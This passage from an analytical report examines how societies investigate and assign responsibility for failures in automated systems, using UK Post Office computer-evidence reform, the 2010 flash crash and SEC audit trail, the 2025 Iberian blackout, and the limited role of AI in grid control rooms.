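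Victims of Capture, an earlier accounting program that some branches used in the 1990s, have had less help. Their convictions fall outside the 2024 Act, so each must go through a review commission and then the Court of Appeal. About 30 were under review in April (Computer Weekly, *Court of Appeal rejects Post Office Capture case delay request*). In June, the Post Office was opposing the appeals that had reached the court, although an influential group had told it there was a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe (Flinders, 2026, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*).

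### What could replace the presumption

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption that computers work correctly. It attributed the Horizon convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court. Requiring prosecutors to show that a system is reliable would not prevent an outright lie, but it would make them at least look into the system, and the defence could then question whoever examined it.

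In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed using the Victims and Courts Bill to restore section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The Capture cases give reason to doubt that this would be enough. Patricia Owen denied stealing £6,000 from her branch, but Canterbury Crown Court convicted her in 1998, while section 69 was still in force. The courts had also made the section easy to satisfy. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for the tills because she knew how they worked. A Fujitsu engineer could probably have vouched for Horizon in the same way.

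Chakrabarti proposed a more flexible version in March. Computer evidence would be admissible if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. This would answer much of the objection about cost, since most evidence would go unchallenged. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron, who backed the amendment, asked how someone could make a case without proper access to the system. A defendant in Castleton's position might not know enough to persuade a court that a challenge was reasonable.

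Disclosing error logs would help courts judge whether computer evidence is reliable. Paul Marshall, a barrister, and eight colleagues, mostly computing experts, proposed a two-stage scheme to the Ministry of Justice, which the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies published. A party relying on computer evidence would first disclose the system's known errors, changes and audit results. If these gave reason for doubt, that party would have to show that the problems had not affected the evidence. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) suggests three tiers of scrutiny for different types of system, with the burden of proof on the prosecution.

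| Proposal | What the party relying on the computer must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restore section 69 | Show that the computer worked properly | A witness who knows little about the software may be enough |
| Chakrabarti's March amendment | Satisfy the court of its reliability if there is a reasonable challenge | The other side may lack the information to mount one |
| Marshall's two stages | Disclose known errors, then show that they did not matter | Logs omit faults that nobody noticed or recorded |
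| Lawal's three tiers | Meet a standard set for that type of system | Courts must agree on how to classify each system |

Marshall's scheme fits the Horizon evidence best, because the known error log finally allowed experts to test the Post Office's claims. It should also add little burden for operators of well-run systems, because they will already keep such a log. For the scheme to work, courts would need to exclude evidence from a party that withheld its logs, and defendants would need money for an expert. A statutory right to an explanation, like the one in the EU's AI Act, would be a poor substitute if the operator could satisfy it by saying that the branch was short of cash.

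Prosecutors still object to the workload. EMM Legal's *Hard Cases Make Bad Laws* says reform could be one of the biggest changes to their obligations in a generation. But other countries already have rules for digital evidence, according to a letter from the minister, Baroness Levitt, to Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the subpostmasters. France requires proof that the evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating it. Arbuthnot told the Lords that these countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt.

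Parallel Parliament reports that Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment after talks with Levitt, and that Arbuthnot understood Levitt would act through the rules of criminal procedure instead. New rules could force prosecutors to disclose more, but Arbuthnot pointed out that they would leave the presumption in place, and he asked for civil courts to make similar changes. In September 2026 the government's website still listed the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) as a closed call for evidence, without an outcome. The site labelled it a publication of the Starmer government, which had by then left office.

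Disclosure itself may become harder to check. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* describes government plans to modernise disclosure at a time when AI can search millions of documents for material that might help the defence. If such a tool had ranked Fujitsu's error log as irrelevant, a defendant would have had to challenge the tool before she could challenge Horizon.

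## Automated share trading and the record of every order

Fujitsu held the main records of Horizon's faults, but the records of American share trading were scattered among exchanges and brokers. As a result, when prices collapsed for about half an hour in May 2010, even the regulators couldn't quickly find out why. The SEC, the US markets regulator, responded by making the industry build a database of every order.

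Share markets are infrastructure because companies raise money in them and pensions depend on their prices. Machines began acting too fast for people to supervise earlier in share markets than in most other infrastructure. A trading firm's computer can place an order and cancel it before a person can read it.

### 6 May 2010

By 2 p.m. on May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was already down about 1.5 percent, and investors were worried about Greece's finances, as Schapiro (2010), then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told the Senate two weeks later. The official account of what followed is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

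At 2:32 p.m. an investment company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's total trading volume in the contracts, regardless of the price or how quickly they sold. The staff didn't name the seller. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) notes that the press had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas, which said that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day and hadn't meant to disrupt the market.

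High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first but soon began selling them, often to one another. These firms use computers that buy and sell within fractions of a second, and they keep few holdings for long. In 14 seconds just after 2:45, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The futures exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover even though the program kept selling for several more minutes.

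By then the fall had spread to shares, because arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, had bought the cheap futures and sold the shares. Many trading firms' systems shut off automatically when prices moved too far, and staff kept them off while they checked the data. With so few real offers left, some orders traded at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to trade at, as low as a cent or as high as $100,000. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The Dow was down about 9 percent at its lowest but closed only about 3 percent lower.

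### How the selling rule fed on itself

The program sold more contracts when trading volume rose, as if higher volume meant that the market could absorb more. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, a program set to sell 9 percent of that volume sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then start passing contracts among themselves and the volume rises to 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though no new buyers want to keep them. The extra 1,800 contracts give the same traders more to pass on, which raises the volume again.

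In his lecture slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Pete Kyle calls this "hot potato" trading and says that it sped up the sale and probably increased its temporary effect on the price. Earlier that year, the same company had spent more than five hours on a sale of the same size, taking price and time into account, and averaged at most 250 contracts a minute. On 6 May it sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes, or about 3,750 a minute. A minimum price in the program would have broken the loop, but would also have left the company holding contracts it wanted to sell in a falling market.

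### The dispute over causes

The regulators' staff treated the large sale as the trigger. The exchange that runs the E-mini market objected that the sale made up less than 9 percent of trading while it lasted, but this is a weak defence because much of the other trading consisted of traders repeatedly buying and reselling the same contracts. A better objection is that large sales usually don't cause crashes. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Bart Chilton (2010) said that there was "no one culprit" and that buyers were already scarce when the sale began. Nanex, a market data company, blamed firms that flooded the exchanges with quotes to slow down their rivals.

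Kyle, Andrei Kirilenko and two other economists studied the high-frequency traders' part in the crash, using the futures exchange's records for 3 to 6 May, which included account numbers. They found that these firms traded on 6 May much as they had on the three previous days. The firms didn't start the crash, but they made it worse by quickly selling what they had just bought, as they usually did. A regulator who inspected each firm's software the day before might have found nothing wrong, because the danger came from how the programs reacted to one another and to an unusually large seller.

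In April 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with 22 criminal counts, according to the wiki Encyclopedia.pub. Sarao had used software to place large E-mini sell orders that he intended to cancel. This practice, known as spoofing, makes other traders expect more selling than there will be. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

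Navinder Sarao's guilty plea established that he had manipulated the market, but not that he caused the flash crash of 6 May 2010. He had used similar methods on many days when no crash followed, and he switched his software off shortly before the steepest fall. It's more plausible that he helped scare buyers away beforehand. Kirilenko and his colleagues couldn't have detected his spoofing because their data covered completed trades, and the evidence of spoofing is in orders that never become trades.

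### Nearly five months of reconstruction

The regulators published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*). The full report is dated 30 September, 147 days after the crash. Analysis took some of that time, but assembling the data was also a serious obstacle. The E-mini traded on a single exchange, which kept one record of its trading. Shares traded on many exchanges and privately through brokers, and each exchange kept its own records in its own format.

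The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) describes regulators having to "cobble together disparate data" from several systems. One of these, the electronic blue sheets system, let the SEC request trading data from brokers. It covered only completed trades, so it couldn't show orders that a firm had changed, cancelled or sent elsewhere. Other records included orders but often lacked a shared identifier for matching the order a broker sent with the one an exchange received. The romaine lettuce investigators had the same trouble linking companies' records.

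### Price limits and pauses

The quickest reform was an automatic pause in trading. Within weeks of the crash, the SEC and the exchanges began a trial that halted trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price rose or fell 10 percent within five minutes. About 30 of these shares had fallen that far on 6 May, according to the Associated Press article *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 ‘flash crash’*.

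In 2013 the exchanges began replacing rules that reacted to bad trades with price bands that prevent them. For most of the day, the shares of the largest companies can trade only within 5 percent of their average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, nobody can sell below $38 or buy above $42, so a sale at one cent is impossible. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The exchanges also halt the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, and again at 13 percent, and close it for the day at 20 percent. The 2010 crash didn't trigger a market-wide halt because the lowest threshold then was a 10 percent fall in the Dow. The newer rules halted the market four times in March 2020.

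These pauses work well because most investors lose little by waiting five minutes, whereas cutting the power to an AI system could also stop every service that relied on it. But on 24 August 2015 the exchanges paused trading in individual securities nearly 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like shares themselves. When some of the shares in a basket weren't trading, dealers struggled to value the fund, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held. A stop that is safe for one part of a market may leave the parts that depend on it without information they need.

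### Limits on each firm

A firm can still ruin itself by trading at prices inside the price bands. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that makes brokers check orders before they reach an exchange. A broker's systems must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes, and the broker must control these checks itself rather than leave them to its customers.

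Knight Capital, one of the largest American share traders, lacked such checks when its system failed on 1 August 2012. Before trading that day, Knight had installed new software on the servers that sent out its orders, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When customers' orders arrived with that signal, the server that had been missed ran the old function. Knight had earlier moved the code that stopped this function once an order was complete, so the server kept sending orders.

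In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new software from the other seven servers, which caused those servers to run the old function too. Knight ended up with billions of dollars of unwanted shares and lost more than $460 million. It needed a rescue within days and soon merged with a rival.

The SEC's rule was already in force. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the orders. Its systems also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule. Knight's records let investigators trace the fault to one server, but only an automatic block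 could have stopped the orders in time to save the company.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC chose to create a complete record of orders across the whole market. The Consolidated Audit Trail covers American shares and share options, and follows each order from the moment a broker receives it until it is executed or cancelled.

Suppose a pension fund tells its broker to sell 1,000 shares. The broker sends 600 to one exchange and 400 to another firm, which forwards them to a second exchange. That exchange sells 250 of them, and the firm cancels the other 150. The broker, the firm and both exchanges each report what they received, what they did and when, with an identifier for the order. A central database joins the identifiers into a chain and gives the chain a single number. An investigator can look up the 150 cancelled shares and trace them back to the pension fund's order.

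The food traceability rule also relies on codes that link one company's records to the next, but it leaves the records with the companies until there is an outbreak. Share traders have to send theirs in advance, even on days when nothing goes wrong. That makes an investigation faster, but it is much more expensive, and the system took 14 years to complete:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | The SEC proposes the audit trail, 20 days after the crash |
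| July 2012 | It orders the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, to design one |
| November 2016 | It approves their plan |
| April 2020 | It lets brokers start reporting in five phases |
| July 2024 | The exchanges and FINRA declare the system complete |
| November 2026 | The SEC proposes to take it over |

In 2016 the planners expected the database to take in 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), it received 154 trillion in 2024, more than ten times as many. The SEC had estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The planned cost was about $3.80 per million records, compared with $1.60 under the 2025 budget at 2024 volumes. Since the cost per record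 fell, the overrun comes from the higher volume, much of it generated by machines that constantly revise their quotes.

The SEC has since allowed cuts, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. Newsfile's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs* (2026) reports that the operators may now delete all data older than three years. This saving could weaken investigations. Prosecutors charged Sarao almost five years after the crash, and a similar case in shares would depend on an investigator having saved the relevant orders before they were deleted.

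### Who pays, and whose names it holds

The exchanges and brokers have fought for years over who pays for the record. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan to split the cost of each trade equally among the exchange (or FINRA, for trades away from the exchanges), the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, calculated that its members would end up paying over 80 percent, partly because they also fund FINRA. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and another trade association sued. In July 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against the plan, mainly because the SEC hadn't justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The court suspended its ruling to give the SEC time to respond. In March 2026 the SEC approved a revised version for two years, and opponents challenged it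 in court within days.

The original plan for the audit trail would have collected investors' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers, alongside everything they bought and sold. The SEC dropped the requirements for personal details in stages from 2020, and in January 2026 it let the operators delete the details they already had. Regulators can still use a coded identifier to follow one investor across several brokers, but they must ask a broker for the investor's name. CEI, a free-market think tank, argued in 2026 that the audit trail still threatens Americans' rights and exceeds the SEC's legal powers. A class action in Texas also disputes the SEC's authority to require the system.

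Removing the names is a good compromise, because an investigator can usually spot suspicious trading before she needs to know who did it. But it doesn't fully answer the objection. The government still has a record of every investor's trades, whether or not it suspects them of anything, and can attach a name with one more request.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail from its 29 current owners (the exchanges and FINRA) and run it through a contractor. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that firms would report much the same information as now and that Congress would fund the system. The SEC recovers its funding through fees on the exchanges, so investors would probably still pay. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and Markets Media quotes an earlier SEC estimate that the transfer would probably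 not finish before late 2027. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* points out that Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, contributed to Project 2025, a conservative policy manifesto that called for abolishing the audit trail. His decision to keep it suggests that regulators have found it hard to do without.

### What a full record achieves

The audit trail lets regulators trace events in the share market that they once had to piece together. According to CNA, the SEC has cited its data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, in which traders profit from advance knowledge of other people's orders. Gensler (2023) notes in *Statement On CAT Funding* that SEC staff also used it for their 2021 report on GameStop, a video game retailer whose shares had soared and crashed that January. But the audit trail doesn't cover futures, where the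 2010 crash began, so after a similar crash investigators would still have to merge its data with the futures exchange's records.

Only authorised regulatory staff can see this data, with good reason, since rivals could use it to copy a firm's strategy. An investor who lost money in a crash therefore depends on the regulators to investigate and publish what they find. Even the firms that supply the data have trouble checking how the SEC uses it. SIFMA complained in 2023 that the SEC wouldn't let them see the data it had relied on when making new rules. That complaint deserves more attention than the one about fees, because a firm can't properly contest a rule if only the regulator can examine the evidence. The SEC could let vetted outside researchers work with the data, much as Kirilenko's co-authors worked with the futures records.

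The record also shows little about motive. A trader who cancels an order may be spoofing or may have changed her mind, and the two look identical in the database. Thousands of cancellations are suspicious, but the case against Sarao also relied on emails in which he asked for software that would cancel his orders whenever the price came close to them. Unlike American rules, European rules require firms to record which algorithm was responsible for an order. An investigator can use that record to find out whose code to ask for, but not what the code was meant to do. Logs of AI agents' actions could have the same gap.

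Causes are even harder to establish. To find out whether the 75,000-contract sale caused the 2010 crash, investigators would have to know what the market would have done if the company had sold more slowly. The other traders' programs would have responded differently to a slower sale, and the record contains their orders but not the programs. Investigators therefore can't rerun the market from the record alone, the way an engineer can rerun one factory's model on old sensor readings.

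## The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal, home to nearly 60 million people, lost power. Trains, traffic lights, cash machines and phone connections failed across the peninsula, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*.

Nobody controlled the whole system that failed. Red Eléctrica runs Spain's high-voltage grid, but other companies own the power stations and local networks, and households own many of the solar panels. As in the 2010 share crash, automatic devices reacted to one another too quickly for people to intervene. Investigators had to piece the events together from many companies' records. They did not list AI among the causes, and the devices mostly followed fixed settings that an engineer could read.

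### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. Spain's main lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV). Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place, so operators have to control it locally.

In an alternating-current grid, some energy moves back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of lines and equipment without doing useful work. Engineers call this flow reactive power and measure it in megavars. Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A long high-voltage line that carries little current supplies more reactive power than it absorbs, so it tends to raise the voltage. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, or by getting power stations to absorb more.

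Spanish rules required conventional power stations to adjust their reactive power to the needs of the grid. Wind and solar plants instead ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the electricity they generated. At a typical setting, a plant generating 100 megawatts (MW) absorbs about 20 megavars. If its output falls to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 megavars, and the local voltage rises even if it is already too high.

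Every large plant also has relays that disconnect it when the voltage at its equipment reaches a threshold. This protects the plant, but the plant then stops absorbing reactive power, which raises the voltage for its neighbours. Relays that all work correctly can therefore disconnect one plant after another. Suppose three plants have thresholds of 440, 442 and 444 kV, and each disconnection adds 3 kV. When the voltage reaches 440 kV, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 443 kV. The second plant then disconnects, which raises the voltage to 446 kV and disconnects the third.

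### From oscillations to collapse

The European Network of Transmission System Operators for Electricity (ENTSO-E), an association of the companies that run Europe's high-voltage grids, set up an expert panel to investigate the blackout. The panel published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report on causes in March 2026. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) presents the factual report, and the media briefing *Expert Panel Final Report* (ENTSO-E, 2026) covers the final report.

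| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30 | Voltage in Spain begins to vary significantly, within the permitted range |
| 12:03 and 12:19 | Two episodes of oscillation begin, each lasting a few minutes |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW, and voltage rises quickly |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
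| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops exporting power to France |

In an oscillation, power swings back and forth across the grid. The panel traced the first episode to a converter, a device that changes one form of current into another. In the second, power swung between Iberia and the rest of Europe. Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure by connecting extra lines, reducing Spain's exports to France and changing how the direct-current link worked. These steps stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage, because the lines were more lightly loaded. Operators had also disconnected some reactors, devices that lower voltage,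 when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. By 12:32, only about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected.

At the fixed power factor in the example above, the 500 MW drop in renewable output would have removed about 100 megavars of absorption in 48 seconds. The disconnection of the Granada transformer then removed another 165 megavars. The voltage on the transformer's grid side was 417.9 kV, well below Spain's limit of 435 kV, but the relay responded to the voltage on the plant's side, which can be higher. A controller watching only the transmission grid would have had no reason to expect the disconnection.

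Staff could still have connected more reactors, but they had to decide to and then switch them by hand, which the panel found was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Once frequency began to fall, automatic equipment disconnected customers, as it should in a power shortage. Disconnecting them couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage, and it may have raised the voltage further, because customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power.

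Engineers restored Spain's grid with power from France and Morocco and from a few stations that can start without outside electricity. Portugal began with two such stations of its own. According to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, Portugal finished at 12:22 a.m. and Spain at 4 a.m.

### An inquiry with missing records

EU law requires a panel to investigate major grid failures. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists 49 members, led by experts from the Austrian and Hungarian grid companies, which the blackout hadn't affected. One member worked for Red Eléctrica and three for the CNMC, the Spanish regulator. These four knew the system well, but the panel also had to examine their employers' conduct.

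The panel relied on Red Eléctrica to collect data from Spanish power companies and local network operators. A month after the blackout, ENTSO-E told Spain's energy minister in *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025) that these companies were reluctant to share their data and had cited confidentiality. They may also have disliked giving evidence to Red Eléctrica, which might blame them. ENTSO-E offered to receive the data directly or through the government.

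Portugal and France supplied their data on time, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. Delays in getting Spain's data slowed the panel. It published its factual report 158 days after the blackout, slightly longer than regulators took to report on the 2010 share crash. Its final report took almost 11 months.

WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it couldn't establish why some plants had disconnected before the collapse, because their owners all said they had no fault records. Many clocks also weren't synchronised accurately enough to show the order of events a fraction of a second apart. A company without fault records can't explain its plant's behaviour, but it's also hard for anyone to prove that the plant disconnected too early, so the company may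 be better off without records unless the law penalises their absence.

Small solar installations were even harder to observe. Local network operators had no production data for generators below 1 MW, which are mostly rooftop panels. If a town uses 50 MW and its rooftop panels generate 20 MW, the substation supplies and measures only the other 30 MW. When the panels switch off, the reading rises to 50 MW, just as it would if residents had turned on 20 MW of appliances.

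In the minute before the Granada disconnection, readings like this rose by about 317 MW across Spain. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel couldn't tell whether small generators had switched off, people had used more electricity, or both. According to pv magazine, two makers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, volunteered combined data from their equipment. One manufacturer's data showed small installations disconnecting, which the grid's operators couldn't see.

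### Three accounts of who was to blame

Spain's government and Red Eléctrica published separate reports within two months, and the panel reviewed both. The government argued that the grid had lacked enough capacity to control voltage. It said that Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few conventional power stations for that day, that several of those running had absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and that some plants had disconnected improperly. Red Eléctrica mainly blamed the power stations for failing to control voltage as the rules required. The large generating companies blamed Red Eléctrica for not scheduling more power stations.

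The scheduling dispute concerned Red Eléctrica's decision about replacing a power station in Andalusia. The station was due to run all day on 28 April but became unavailable the evening before. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight, but after checking the grid's security in the morning, decided it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day.

The final report found weaknesses on every side:

| Party | The panel's findings |
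|---|---|
| Red Eléctrica | It switched reactors by hand and didn't monitor in real time how far power stations departed from the reactive power it needed |
| Conventional power stations | Several failed to match the required reactive power for even 75 percent of the time |
| Renewable plants | They didn't respond to changes in voltage, and many had protection settings that broke the rules or didn't suit the grid |
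| Spanish rules | They allowed up to 435 kV on the grid, close to the point where plants could disconnect, and attached no financial consequence to missing the 75 percent target |

This is closest to the government's account. It supports part of what Red Eléctrica and the generators said about each other, but not either side's claim that the other was mainly at fault. *Shedding light on the Iberian blackout* (Sanchez Molina, 2025) had already concluded that the factual report was closest to the government's account. Operators of renewable plants also have a good defence, because the rules required their plants to use a fixed power factor. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, rejects the popular explanations that Spain had too much renewable energy or too little inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators.

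An explanation with many causes also suits anyone who might otherwise be blamed. The state owns a fifth of Redeia, Red Eléctrica's parent company. Libertad Digital's *Lluvia de expedientes de la CNMC por el apagón* (2026) reports that Spain's main opposition party accused the government, Red Eléctrica and the CNMC of trying to dilute their responsibility. The party cited recordings in which grid operators discussed the problems months, weeks and hours before the blackout. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* notes that Red Eléctrica still denied any wrongdoing after the final report.

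The panel left liability to national authorities. In April 2026, the CNMC opened a case against Red Eléctrica for an alleged "very serious" infringement and 19 cases against power plants for "serious" ones, according to Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica por infracción "muy grave"* (2026). El Español's *Competencia abre varios expedientes sancionadores por el apagón del 28-A* (2026) reported that the CNMC acted on the last working day before a one-year time limit. It has since opened more cases, and expects to close about 50 cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last (Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026)). The first penalties it has proposed are for minor infringements, with a maximum of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026).

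Even these fines may not settle who was responsible for the blackout, because the CNMC says that the alleged breaches don't in themselves mean that a company caused it. In Bovens's terms, one forum has already explained the event, but it didn't judge anybody. The CNMC is a second forum, and it is judging companies for conduct that it doesn't claim explains the blackout. Its position as judge is also awkward because it had confirmed that voltages as high as 435 kV were acceptable.

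### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't see. They are also tightly coupled, so one event causes another too quickly for anyone to step in. Small faults that are harmless alone can combine into a disaster. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. He warned that adding safety devices can make a system more complex and create new ways for it to fail.

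Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers in California replied by studying organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that rarely fail despite using dangerous technology. They attributed this record to habits that managers can encourage. Staff in these organisations train constantly, report small errors before they grow, keep backups, and let whoever knows most take charge in an emergency. Emery Roe and Paul Schulman later studied the control room of California's grid and found that skilled controllers kept power flowing by improvising when the rules didn't cover a problem.

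The last half-hour in Spain fits Perrow's theory well. The measures taken to damp the oscillations raised the voltage, and relays that protected individual plants helped bring down the grid. Iberia lost synchronism with the European grid only 22 seconds after the Granada disconnection, so even the most skilled controller could have done little. Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but fairly predictable in how their parts interact. That seems less true now that a grid includes thousands of plants, many of which the operator can't observe.

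The months before the blackout fit the high-reliability account better. Spain allowed voltages up to 435 kV, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Power stations missed a target that nobody monitored in real time. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025, since updated to include the final report) concludes that the exact path of the failure would have been hard to predict but that the weaknesses behind it were visible. The CNMC went further and said in March 2026 that existing tools could have prevented the blackout.

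Both theories are hard to refute. Perrow's supporters can attribute a long safe record to luck, and his critics can say that any organisation that fails wasn't reliable enough. But the evidence from Spain counts against the view that such accidents are inevitable. Albustami and Taha simulated a large grid with the same weaknesses, and it collapsed when renewable output dropped. When they let the renewable plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage, no plant disconnected. The panel also said its remedies were already technically feasible.

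High-reliability research offers less help with getting companies to adopt the practices it describes. Unlike the crew of an aircraft carrier, who share a commander and a purpose, the companies on Spain's grid are separate businesses. A company that admits to a fault in its relays may help a regulator or a rival build a case against it.

### What the United States changed after 2003

American lawmakers dealt with a similar problem by making grid companies' duties enforceable. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in Ohio, where FirstEnergy's power lines touched overgrown trees while a software fault had disabled the alarms in the company's control room. A joint American and Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy had broken several of the industry's reliability standards, but nobody could fine the company because the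 standards were voluntary.

In 2005, the US Congress provided for mandatory grid reliability standards, and the first took effect in June 2007. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry-funded body, drafts the standards and oversees audits. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves the standards and can order changes. The law allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, a limit that has since risen with inflation. After a blackout in Florida in 2008, the utility Florida Power & Light settled for $25 million.

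The 2003 investigators had also struggled with clocks that disagreed, and they recommended synchronised recorders. American standards now require recording equipment at important points on the grid, and in 2025 the Commission approved a standard that extends this requirement in stages to large wind, solar and battery plants. A similar rule would have helped the Iberian panel more than another request for cooperation, because owners would have had to answer for failing to make a recording.

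Europe already had binding rules for grids in 2025, so the main contrast with the United States is in enforcement. A Spanish power station that missed the 75 percent target faced no financial consequence. American companies have a stronger reason to comply, but they also vote on the draft standards that will bind them, and auditors can reward good paperwork more than good engineering. Regulators also tend to write standards after a disaster. Texas suffered long blackouts in freezing weather in February 2021, and a mandatory standard requiring power stations to prepare for the cold came only afterwards. The national standards don't cover rooftop solar, so American investigators could face the same gap in their evidence as the Iberian panel.

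### AI in the control room

Grid operators mostly use AI for forecasts and office work. Britain's system operator uses solar forecasts that Open Climate Fix, a non-profit, produces from satellite images. In 2025 California's operator announced a trial of software that uses a language model to search and summarise reports of equipment outages. In both cases, staff still make the decisions.

A controller who had to approve each response would have been too slow in the final 38 seconds in Spain. This is a problem for the advice, repeated in the joint guidance of December 2025, to keep a person involved in decisions about active control. But the fast equipment that the panel recommended doesn't need AI. Power stations can adjust their reactive power automatically, and so can STATCOMs, devices that respond within a fraction of a second. Both can follow rules that engineers set and test beforehand.

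AI could be more useful earlier, when staff still have time to act on a warning. Albustami and Taha's software shows how hard this would be. It uses a conventional mathematical model of the grid to simulate possible events and predict which would set off a chain of disconnections. In a simulation of a grid like Spain's, it flagged the drop in renewable output before it happened, but it also flagged 45 of the other 73 events it checked. A controller would have received a long list of dangers with little indication of which was coming. The researchers tested the software only against other simulations.

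A 2026 paper in the journal *Smart Cities* proposes 111 controls for AI in the electricity sector. Spain's experience suggests that even good controls would achieve little unless someone monitored compliance and could penalise breaches.

Software can't make up for missing measurements either. When Albustami and Taha gave their software voltages measured on the plants' side of the transformer, it could confirm that 110 of 185 simulated events wouldn't cause further disconnections. With measurements only from the transmission grid, it couldn't reach a conclusion about 98 percent of the plants. An AI system in a control room would face the same limit until plant owners installed the instruments and shared the readings.

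## American air traffic in autumn 2026

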